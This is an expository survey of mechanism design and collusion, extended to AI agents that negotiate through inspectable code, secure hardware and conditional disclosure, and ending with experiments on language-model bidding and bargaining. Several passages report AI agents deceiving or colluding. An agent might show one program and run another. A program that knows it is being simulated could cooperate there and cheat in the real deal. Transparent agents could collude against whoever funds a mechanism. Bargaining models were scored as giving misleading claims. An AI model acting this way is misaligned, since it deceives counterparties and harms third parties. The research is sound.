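The uniform example with fresh values shows why, assuming only the traders know when they arrived. A buyer whose value is 0 can stay hidden for a period and then join as if it had just arrived. It loses nothing by waiting because it would not have traded. When it joins, it receives an average rent of 1/6 for its new value, plus whatever a newly arrived buyer with value 0 receives. To get the buyer to join now, the contract must offer it at least the discounted value of that total. A buyer whose value is 0 next period could also wait, so each later period adds another discounted 1/6 to the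 gain the contract must offer.

Buyers and sellers must therefore each receive the entire gains from trade, so an outsider has to contribute 1/6 per period on average, however patient the traders are. Offering worse terms to late arrivals does not help, because traders who really did arrive late must also be willing to join and trade efficiently. A marketplace could avoid the problem if it could observe when each trader first became able to trade and exclude anyone who had waited.

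## Collusion among the participants

The conditions for honesty so far compare telling the truth with lying alone, but parties can also lie together. In a subsidised sale under VCG payments, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost, the seller receives the buyer's reported value and an outsider covers the difference. If the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 0, the buyer pays nothing, the seller receives 1 and the outsider pays 1, whatever the good is worth to either of them.

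Suppose the buyer values the good at 0.4 and the seller values it at 0.5. If both are honest, they don't trade and no money changes hands. If they lie, the buyer gets the good for nothing and the seller gets 1 for it. The seller can then buy it back for 0.45, which benefits both again. If every pair in the uniform example does this, the average subsidy rises from 1/6 to 1.

The buyer and seller can collude without an enforceable agreement. If the seller always reports 0, the buyer gets the good free with any report above 0, so reporting 1 is as good as any other report. If the buyer always reports 1, the seller receives 1 for any report below 1. These false reports are therefore an equilibrium for every pair of types, even though truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for each party.

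Payments that cap the outsider's contribution also limit this loss. A colluding pair can draw at most 1/4 under Le and colleagues' competitive pivot mechanism and gains nothing by lying under the constant-deficit version of the AGV mechanism.

### Coalitions in Groves mechanisms

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no Groves mechanism can rule out coordinated misreporting. An efficient mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy for individuals cannot also make it one for groups of a given larger size, even if only groups of that size can form. Each party's Groves payment includes the others' reported values, so one group member can raise another's payment by exaggerating. A designer who knows which groups exist can treat each as a single party, but designers rarely know this.

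In one of their examples, three people decide on a project that costs nothing. It is worth −3 to the first person and 1 to each of the others, so the group should reject it. If the other two each report 3, the group accepts the project. Under VCG neither pays anything, because the remaining reports would total zero if either one were left out. Each gains 1 and the first person loses 3. But the plan is risky if the two don't know the first person's report. If it were −5, the project would still go ahead, and each would pay 2 for something worth 1.

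The risk matters more in large populations. Green and Laffont show that, in a model with normally distributed values, groups much smaller than the square root of the population are unlikely to gain more than a negligible amount per member. The best amount to exaggerate also depends on the size of the group, so people colluding without communicating have to guess how many others are doing the same. A single buyer and seller who trade with an outsider's money do not have this difficulty.

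### Side contracts

Colluders face their own mechanism-design problem, because each knows its own type but not the others'. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, studied what a designer can achieve when the colluding parties face this problem. In their approach, a third party proposes a side contract after the designer announces the rules. The colluders report their types to this third party, which tells them what to report to the designer and arranges payments between them.

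The side contract must meet three conditions. The colluders must find it best to be honest with the third party. No type may expect to do worse under the side contract than by refusing it and playing the designer's mechanism alone. And the payments between the colluders must sum to zero. Laffont and Martimort assume that the colluders keep to the contract even though no court would enforce it. This assumption stands in for the trust that people build through repeated dealings.

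These conditions can protect a mechanism from collusion. In the uniform example, no trade worth less than 1/4 takes place in the best equilibrium of the double auction, so the buyer and the seller would like a side contract that recovers those trades. But the auction and the side contract together would form a voluntary mechanism with a balanced budget, and no such mechanism yields expected total gains above the 9/64 that the auction already provides.

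Economists often assumed that the designer could prevent collusion by controlling how the parties communicate. That control would fail if, for instance, two bidders had a channel the designer did not know about.

### Why bets on correlated types invite collusion

Laffont and Martimort found that when types are independent, a designer who is allowed to treat the parties differently can prevent collusion without any loss. Collusion is harder to prevent when types are correlated, because the bets that deter a party from lying alone also reward parties for lying together.

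The weaker the correlation between the parties' types, the more they can gain by colluding. In the bet described earlier, each party wins if the two reports match and loses if they differ. When types match with probability 0.8, deterring a lie that would gain K requires a prize of K/3 for each party, so two parties who agree always to give the same report win 2K/3 between them every time. When types match with probability 0.51, each prize is 24.5K, and the pair wins 49K every time.

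The third party that made trade efficient in the earlier example with q = 0.55 is also vulnerable to collusion. It breaks even because it collects 0.55 when the buyer values the good at 1 and the seller values it at 3, and pays out 0.225 when the types match. A colluding pair can always submit matching reports, arrange the trade privately and take 0.225 from the third party.

In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998, published in 2000), Laffont and Martimort worked out how a designer should respond to collusion. A government decides how much of a public good to provide for two people, each of whom has a high or a low value for it. The values are positively correlated, and the government wants to avoid spending taxpayers' money. Without collusion, it could provide the efficient amount and leave neither person any rent by using bets that penalise two high reports and reward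 two low ones. If the two can collude, these bets would lead a pair with high values to agree that one of them should report a low value, and a pair with different values to agree that both should report low values.

When correlation is weak, the best collusion-proof rule leaves a rent to people with high values and provides less than the efficient amount unless both reports are high. As the correlation approaches zero, this outcome approaches the one for independent types. Without collusion, the outcome instead changes abruptly at zero, because even the slightest correlation lets the government take all the rents. When correlation is almost perfect, the government can get close to full efficiency despite collusion. It can break up the collusion by providing nothing when the reports differ, and this loses little efficiency because the values seldom differ.

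### Giving the colluders the whole surplus

In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) found a general way to remove the gain from collusion. The designer fixes its own payoff in advance and leaves the rest to the parties, which Che and Kim call "selling the firm to the coalition."

In Che and Kim's example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder gets the job and receives the higher bid, which averages 2/3. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids 1 and the buyer pays 1. Under Che and Kim's mechanism, the buyer instead pays exactly 2/3 to the supplier who bids higher. That supplier then pays the other its bid to do the job.

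In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3, so suppliers with costs of 0.3 and 0.6 bid 0.6 and 0.7. The buyer pays 2/3 in total. The cheaper supplier receives 0.6 and gains 0.3, while the other keeps the remaining amount, about 0.067. Whatever they bid, the suppliers' combined gain is 2/3 minus the cost of the job. Colluding cannot increase it, because honest competition already gives the job to the cheaper supplier. The buyer could get the same result by paying a consortium 2/3 and letting it choose who does the work.

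Sometimes the designer wants an inefficient outcome because it reduces the information rents the designer must pay. Colluders who own the whole surplus would then prefer the efficient outcome, but they would have to pay each other information rents to reach it. Che and Kim show that these rents would exceed the money available, for the same reason that efficient bilateral trade runs a deficit.

The result requires risk-neutral parties who can bear losses, and a designer who knows the distribution of types. The other conditions depend on who may collude.

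| Who may collude | Types | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All the parties | Independent | None |
| Both of two parties | Correlated | The method does not work |
| All of three or more parties | Correlated | A restriction on how the types are related |
| Only some of the parties | Mostly studied for independent types | The designer can identify at least two colluders, and could achieve the same outcome without collusion by rules that keep everyone honest and willing to take part once all types are known |

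The parties must also accept the mechanism before they can collude. Suppose the suppliers' costs are 0.9 and 0.96. They bid 0.8 and 0.82 and together lose 0.233, so both would have refused to take part if they had compared costs first. *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) examines rings that can coordinate on participation as well as on bids. It reports that a seller can still do as well as without collusion if at least one bidder stays outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if the best auction without collusion would sometimes leave the good unsold.

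### Balanced budgets and larger groups

A balanced budget also prevents a buyer and a seller from profiting at an outsider's expense. Under the AGV payments, they can share only the gains from trade, which honest reports maximise. Neither can exploit the other at the signing stage, because with the 1/4 fee, a buyer who plans to be honest expects to gain 1/12 whatever the seller reports, and the same holds for an honest seller.

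With three or more participants, two can collude to take money from the rest. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, gives an example in which three people decide whether to carry out a project. Each values it at −6 or 10 with equal probability, so it should go ahead if at least two value it at 10. Suppose the first person values it at −6 and the second at 10, and both report 10. Under AGV payments, their combined payoff rises from 1 to 6 if the third person values the project at −6, and from 3 to 4 if that value is 10. The third person's average payoff falls from 5 to 1. The AGV formula allows this because it divides the payment for each report equally among the others, even when the report helps one of them and harms another.

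Markets that balance their budgets, or leave a surplus, have similar weaknesses. In the earlier example of McAfee's trade reduction, the buyer who bids 0.6 does not trade, but that bid sets the price paid by the buyers who bid 0.9 and 0.8. If those two persuade the third, who loses nothing by agreeing, to bid 0.4 instead, the same trades take place at 0.45. The two buyers save 0.3 in total, while the organiser loses 0.2 and the sellers lose 0.1.

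### Payments between each pair

*Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (Safronov, 2018) removes this opportunity by having each pair of parties compensate each other directly. The mechanism processes the reports one at a time, in an order announced beforehand. If a report raises another party's expected payoff from the decision, that party pays the reporter the increase. If the report lowers it, the reporter pays that party the decrease.

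In Csóka's example, each person initially expects 3 from the project. If the first reports −6, the other two expect only 2.5 each, so the first pays each of them 0.5. If the second also reports −6, the project cannot go ahead. The third person's expectation falls from 2.5 to 0, so the second pays the third 2.5. The first person's expectation rises from −1.5 to 0, so the first pays the second 1.5.

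An honest party is fully compensated for any effect that the others' reports have on it. The payments it receives for its own reports average zero, because the good and bad news in honest reports cancel out on average. Its average payoff is therefore 3 whatever the others do. The three guarantees add up to 9, which is the largest total the group can achieve. Two colluders receive whatever total the group achieves minus the third party's 3, so they do best by being honest, which makes the total as large as possible.

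The table shows the combined payoff of the first two people in the example, with the pairwise payments averaged over all possible orders.

| Third person's value | AGV, honest | AGV, both report 10 | Pairwise payments, honest | Pairwise payments, both report 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The guarantee also makes every equilibrium efficient. In any equilibrium each party gets at least its guaranteed amount, since it could always get that much by being honest, and only efficient decisions produce enough to give everyone their guaranteed amounts.

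### Collusion over time

Repeated reports create more opportunities to collude. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) shows how two parties can exploit Athey and Segal's balanced team mechanism. In its example, Blue and Red will each turn out to value a project at 4 or 1, and the project would cost Green 6, so it is worthwhile only if both value it at 4. In every round before the decision, Blue and Red each report the current probability that their own value will be 4.

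When Blue lowers its reported probability, it receives twice the reduction multiplied by Red's previous report, and when it raises its report, it pays an amount calculated the same way. Red faces the same rule, and the other parties fund or receive each payment in equal shares. Suppose Blue and Red both report 1 in one round and 0 in the next. Each receives 2 for the reduction. Both can then return to 1 without paying anything, because the other's previous report was 0, and repeat the cycle. If Green is the only other party, Blue and Red each make a net gain of 1 per cycle and Green loses 2. Blue and Red need no agreement to do this, because once either starts, the other gains by joining in.

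Processing the reports one at a time stops this. The price of a change, averaged over the two possible orders, depends equally on the other party's old and new reports. So Blue and Red pay as much to raise their reports as they receive for lowering them.

In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to a general setting in which parties learn new information and the group makes decisions over time. Each party can secure its expected payoff by being truthful, and these payoffs again sum to the largest possible total. The result still holds if the parties take private actions or observe one another's true past types. For two parties who never receive new information in the same period, the mechanism is the same as the balanced team mechanism, which therefore already protects a buyer and a seller who learn their values at different times from this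 kind of manipulation.

The guarantees apply before the parties learn their types, so a party that learns its type is unfavorable may still want to leave. Safronov shows that adjusted payments can make participation voluntary at the interim stage under certain assumptions. The types must also be independent, and the designer must know their distributions. According to Csóka's 2026 paper, even a small departure from independence undermines the exact version of the dynamic mechanism.

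A designer who lacks that knowledge can sometimes keep the guarantees by accepting some inefficiency. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) proposes a mechanism for a group that repeatedly decides who should get a single good. The mechanism fixes how many times each member receives the good and achieves about 87% of the highest possible total utility, without using a prior or money.

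When a buyer must first choose a team from competing contractors, Csóka suggests a first-price tender, which holds each winner to the terms of its own offer. Contractors who secretly coordinate separate bids can do no better than if they had openly bid as a consortium, provided the other contractors' offers stay the same. They may still gain by not competing with each other, so the buyer needs enough rivals outside the group.

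## Whether AI agents can commit, prove what they know and pay

Many of the conditions described so far are hard for people to meet. A buyer may break a contract signed early, cannot easily prove what a good is worth to them, and may lack the money to pay a penalty. AI agents that negotiate for people or companies could make some of these conditions easier to meet, because others can inspect a program's code, run copies of it and control what it remembers.

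### Commitment through code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The prisoner's dilemma can be played this way. In it, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting whatever the other does. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate. The other program would defect against a player who submitted anything else, so neither gains by switching. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium.

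If programs cooperate only with identical code, a single extra space prevents cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program, which cooperates if it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. Caspar Oesterheld's alternative cooperates with a small probability without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates what its opponent would do against it and does the same. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

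Reading another agent's code has been harder in practice than in theory. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), program analysis was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of a counterpart's code. Agents may know only that they belong to the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues represent this limited knowledge by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased cooperation.

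Conditional commitment alone does not make trade efficient. Forges proved in 2013 that if players can make their actions depend on each other's commitments but cannot prove their types, equilibrium payoffs must still be incentive compatible. In the uniform example, a buyer and a seller who already know their own values can therefore still achieve at most 84% of the first-best gains.

### Adopting a protocol early

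Developers could build the AGV payments into their agents before any particular deal arises. Whether this counts as ex ante agreement depends on what the agents' principals, the people or companies they act for, already know. *AI Mediators* (2025) treats the choice of agents as a game in which each player picks the agent that serves it best given the others' choices. A company that chooses an agent to buy a patent it has already valued decides at the interim stage, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to that choice.

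A company may know its values but not whether it will buy or sell in future trades. Suppose it values each good at v and is equally likely to be the buyer or the seller. Under the AGV payments with the 1/4 fee, its expected payoff is v²/2 − 1/12 as a buyer and (1 − v)²/2 − 1/12 as a seller. The average of the two is always positive, with a minimum of 1/24 at v = 1/2, so every company would adopt the protocol. Each company is in much the same position as a half-owner in a partnership.

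This works only if the protocol still binds the company after it learns its role. A buyer with a value below about 0.41 would rather leave, and a company that only buys would never have joined with such a value. Code can bind an agent, but the principal may be able to switch it off and send another. Preventing that requires a contract, a deposit or control by someone else.

### Conditional disclosure

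An agent that can prove its type may still not want to. If a buyer proves that it values the good at 0.9 and the seller can then name the price, the buyer will pay almost 0.9. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, where a party that learns another's type can set terms that leave the other no better off than if it had stayed out.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let each player make disclosure depend on the others' commitments. Players learn their types, which are drawn from a common prior, and then simultaneously submit commitment devices. Each device examines the others and determines which players to disclose its own player's type to and what action to take. A player can disclose its exact type or nothing, but never a false type. The players also trust a shared source of random numbers, and the devices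 always carry out their commitments.

For a buyer and a seller, an equilibrium works as follows:

1. Each device checks whether the other is the agreed device.
2. If it is, both disclose their values, and they trade at the midpoint whenever b exceeds s.
3. If it is not, the agreed device discloses nothing and refuses to trade.

A buyer who submits a different device gains nothing. With the agreed device, a buyer of value b in the uniform example expects to gain b²/4, and the two parties together obtain the full 1/6. If the parties only reported their values, a buyer facing an honest seller would do best to claim two thirds of its true value. The agreed device prevents this because it discloses only true types, so the rule does not have to be incentive compatible.

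DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of these games are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. Interim individual rationality requires that each type of a player get at least the lowest payoff the other players could hold it to if they shared their information with one another but not with that player. In bilateral trade, one player can hold the other to that payoff by refusing to trade.

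In their motivating example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its army's strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack, so the first country refuses. Conditional disclosure lets it reveal its strength only to an opponent that has committed not to attack.

Buyers with values above about 0.85 would gain more in the double auction than under midpoint prices with proof, because proof takes away their information rents. Other prices can compensate them, because the total gain rises from 9/64 in the auction to 1/6 with proof. That is enough to give every type its expected payoff from the auction plus about 0.013, although some money then changes hands without a trade.

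To avoid requiring identical devices, DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a program that simulates the others and discloses if they would disclose and carry out the agreed actions. With probability ε, it stops simulating and cooperates if the others disclose. This leaves it slightly exploitable. A player can gain at most

ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by submitting another program, where ū is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1% and ū is 1, the limit is about 0.02. The programs must not know whether they are in a simulation, because one that knew could cooperate there and cheat in the real interaction.

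### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

An agent could show its counterpart a cooperative program and then run a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge both this problem and the risk that source code exposes the private information it is supposed to protect. They suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from its private data, or putting copies of the agents in a secure box. Inside the box, the copies could inspect each other and report only the agreed actions and disclosures. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

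Trusted execution environments (TEEs) already approximate such a box by isolating a program from the operator of the computer it runs on. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a distant party can check the signature using the manufacturer's keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that extends this protection from the processor to the graphics chips, covering a model's weights, prompts and output.

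Attestation still requires trust in the manufacturer, its firmware and key management, and whoever physically hosts the machine, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such system. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged attestations on current server hardware using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

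Therefore, when two companies negotiate with each other, neither should host the machine. A cloud provider can host it, but the companies then depend on a third party. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that the hardware is in a secure location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsements by organisations as a defence against physical attacks.

Even genuine attestation identifies a program without showing what it will do. This is a particular problem for neural networks, whose commitments may be implicit in their weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. Agents also have to respond sensibly to the evidence. In simulations from *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), a failed attestation made all ten language models disclose less, but a successful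 one also made three of them disclose less.

### Selling a secret

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies secure hardware to the sale of an invention. The inventor knows the invention's value, ω, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and working alone can earn a fraction α of it. An investor could realise the full value but will not pay before seeing the invention, and after seeing it could use it without paying. Without the hardware, the inventor therefore reveals nothing, and the two make no deal.

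In the proposed solution, the inventor and the investor both send agents into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the agents divide the gain from trade equally. If both agents accept, the system releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything. If the invention is worth ω = 0.5 and the inventor could capture a share α = 0.4 of that value alone, the inventor would earn 0.2 alone but receives 0.35 through the deal, and the investor gains 0.15. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure and investment are the unique equilibrium outcome if the agents follow their principals' interests and the hardware is secure enough for an invention of that value.

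To protect more valuable inventions, they divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Each colluder would get ω/k if nobody noticed, and pay a penalty C if anyone did. If each breach has an independent probability p of detection, the secret is safe up to a value of

Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With a detection rate p of 20%, one provider can protect a secret worth 0.25C, and three can protect one worth about 2.9C. But if p is 1%, three providers can protect a secret worth only 0.09C. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator of one real system could extract secrets and profit from them undetected, so a high detection rate is a strong assumption.

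Deletion is useful for more than inventions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests that agents could share valuations in secure hardware and then provably forget them, so that the information could not affect later negotiations. This limits how much an agent can lose by disclosing its valuation truthfully, but does not show that it has done so.

### Proving a valuation

Cryptography can prove that a party has not changed its report. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes commitment schemes in which a sender fixes a message without revealing it, then later reveals it with a guarantee that it is unchanged. A buyer and a seller could use one to submit AGV reports without either seeing the other's first. The scheme would not prove that the buyer's report matches what the good is worth to the buyer.

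*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how the person running a mechanism can commit to it and run it without revealing its rules. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Participants can verify, without a mediator, that honesty is in their interest and that the outcome follows from the hidden rules.

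These proofs do not reveal preferences. A seller may be able to document its costs with signed invoices, but a buyer's value often depends on plans that no document records. A company can prove that a valuation program run on certain files produced the number 0.6, but the company chose the program and the files, so the number may not be its true value. Stephenson and colleagues' result avoids this difficulty because the investor's agent can inspect the invention and assess its value directly.

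Conditional disclosure can prevent an agent from lying about its value and still leave its principal free to install a false one. Suppose each principal learns its true value and then installs a value in its agent. The agents prove their installed values to each other and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. Choosing a value to install is then the same as choosing an offer in the double auction, so buyers install values that are too low, sellers install values that are too high, and some worthwhile trades still fail.

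The theorem applies more directly when the relevant information is a verifiable fact. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) describes a chip supplier that privately knows whether it can deliver a new-generation chip, and a laptop manufacturer that privately knows how modern its other components will be. Both facts can be verified by the time production starts, so the companies can agree in advance how to divide profits in each case, without relying on honest reports.

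### Shared models and shared beliefs

Two copies of one model, given the same evidence about a market, are likely to form similar beliefs about how values are distributed. If each can also use hardware to verify that the other is a copy, they may come closer to a common prior than most human traders do.

The AGV mechanism can make honesty optimal even if the shared beliefs are wrong. In the earlier example, a buyer exaggerated its value because it knew that sellers' costs reached only 1/2, while the designer believed they reached 1. If the buyer's agent shares the designer's mistake, it reports honestly and trade remains efficient. The mistake affects only how the gains are divided. The buyer receives 1/12 on average and the seller 5/24. But if the principal gives its agent better sales data, the agent no longer shares the designer's belief and may gain by lying.

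Using the same model does not make the parties' types correlated, because their types are their principals' valuations. Two unrelated companies' valuations do not become more alike because the companies use the same software. Side bets on the other party's report would therefore have no additional correlation to exploit.

Copies might make the same errors when they estimate a good's value, but this correlation may not help either. In the earlier example where each value had a common and a private component, correlation made a subsidy unnecessary on average because nobody knew the common component. But two copies with the same inputs can both calculate it, which leaves only the private components unknown. The parties then need the same subsidy of 1/6 as in the uniform example.

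Mutual transparency can also make collusion easier. Programs that can verify each other's commitments could carry out side contracts automatically, without relying on trust, at the expense of anyone who covers the mechanism's deficit.

### Payment and escrow

A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that can hold money and release it when set conditions are met. It could enforce the AGV payments in the uniform example if the buyer deposited 3/4 and the seller 1/4, the most each could owe under the version with the 1/4 fee. The buyer then could not withhold a payment owed when no trade takes place. But the contract cannot create money for a subsidy, and it needs outside evidence to verify that a car has reached its buyer.

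An agent's budget limits what its principal can lose through a mistake. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that when the inventor's share is 60%, the investor's expected gain stays positive until the size of payment errors reaches 0.6 with a budget cap, or 0.4 without one. The investor still bears any overpayment up to the cap. A cap also limits which mechanisms an agent can use, because the agent cannot cover losses on a large side bet.

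If the secure hardware fails, the party whose secret or money it protected bears the loss unless someone else is liable. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from Secret, a system for smart contracts with confidential data, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. They also broke the protections of BuilderNet, which uses secure hardware to process millions of dollars on Ethereum each month. A deposit held in such a system is safe only while its keys stay secret. Stephenson and colleagues recommend clearer liability rules for data leaks and misbehaving agents.

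### Commitments that clash

Agents that can prove their values and guarantee payment still have to agree on a price. Suppose a buyer proves a value of 0.9 and a seller proves a cost of 0.3, so the gain from trade is 0.6. If the buyer's program requires at least half of the gain, it will pay no more than 0.60. If the seller's requires at least 70%, it will accept no less than 0.72. They do not trade, even though both know that they could gain.

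DiGiovanni (2026) examines this problem in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AIs. The model has two phases. The first ends when each agent knows the single program that the other has committed to. In the second, the programs state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each agent does what its program stated, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict.

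Agents make most of their strategic choices in the first phase. At any time, an agent can restrict the programs it may later use, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new capabilities. Its commitments can be partial, leaving the final program open. For example, it might rule out accepting less than half, hand later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or adopt auditable norms of impartiality.

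An agent that waits before committing can learn more and make more sophisticated commitments, but it also gives the other agent time to commit to a high demand. It might therefore stop receiving information, to show that such a demand cannot influence it. If both agents do this, they may lock in incompatible demands. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments, as well as cooperative ones, more credible.

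DiGiovanni's model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information, so it does not show another way around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. It also does not assume that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. The conditional-disclosure theorem relies on that assumption. It proves that an efficient equilibrium exists, but agents reach it only if they submit compatible devices.

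Even when agents can prove what they know, that does not settle which agreement is fair. In an example from de Clippel and colleagues, one standard bargaining solution gives a supplier with a new chip $4 million, another gives it $4.5 million, and a third gives it an even chance of $4 million or $5 million. Their bargaining game favours the $4.5 million solution as the risk of accidental disagreement becomes small, but this result depends on the game's particular rules. Developers could agree on a rule for dividing gains before their agents meet, though developers who expect to represent mainly buyers may want a different rule from those who expect to represent mainly sellers.

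## How present AI agents behave in bargaining and in mechanisms

A mechanism can make honesty the best choice, but trade is efficient only if agents recognise this and report honestly. In the uniform example with an honest seller, a buyer who reports 10% less than the good is worth to them reduces the gains from trade by 1% of the first-best level, and one who reports a third less reduces them by 11%. The share lost is the square of the proportional error. It is the same under Groves and AGV payments because both use the same rule to decide who gets the good.

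### Bidding in truthful auctions

The simplest test is a second-price auction, which is VCG for a single good. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, analysed 14,073 sealed bids by four older language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3). Each auction had three bidders with values between $0 and $49. Under the standard rules, all four models bid too little, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30.

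In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared bids by five models with bids by people in published experiments, across seven auction settings. They used more than 5,000 GPT-4o bidders and smaller samples from the other models. In second-price auctions, people mostly erred by bidding above their values, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly erred by bidding below theirs. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its value.

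The older models' mistakes seem to come from using a first-price strategy in other kinds of auction. Before bidding, each model in Zhu and colleagues' experiments wrote a short plan, and the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. But GPT-4o planned to do it in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, so the payment rule hardly affected its plans.

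Explaining the rule helped, though some other prompts made the bids worse. The table shows the average distance between bid and value across the four older models.

| Addition to the standard rules | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| The possible outcomes, set out case by case | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
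| A question about what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| An instruction to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two improvements were statistically significant as planned comparisons but narrowly missed the usual threshold when Zhu and colleagues corrected for all twenty prompts they tried. Changing the format also helped. When the price rose step by step and each model only had to say whether it would stay in, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20.

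An error of $3.20 is about 13% of the average value. A buyer who understated its value by that proportion in the uniform example would lose less than 2% of the gains. But some bids were off by $10 to $20, and large errors reduce the gains disproportionately.

Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard rules, the models' bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rule to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT models kept bidding their values. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which is two thirds of value with three bidders. A buyer's agent that made this mistake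 in the uniform example would lose the 11% calculated above. Whoever runs a mechanism should therefore test its exact wording with the models that will use it.

Other experiments, including *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) and *Artificial Institutions* (2026), put language models into double auctions with several traders on each side. *Artificial Institutions* has four buyers and four sellers. High efficiency in such a market is weak evidence that the traders bid well. In a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder, cited in Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), simulated traders who bid at random but never at a loss came close to the efficiency of human traders. When there is only one buyer and one seller, there are no competitors to make up for their mistakes.

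### Bargaining with private information

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller exchanged messages and prices, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. Each of five models played against itself in 320 trials across ten goods and four conditions. In the four conditions, both agents knew both valuations, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each agent knew only its own.

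GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, 2 means withholding information, and higher scores mean openness. For credulity, 2 means weighing the other side's claims critically, and higher scores mean trusting them more. The table covers the conditions in which only one agent knew both valuations.

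| Model | Share of the gain to an uninformed buyer | Share of the gain to an uninformed seller | Honesty of the informed seller / buyer | Credulity of the uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
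| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

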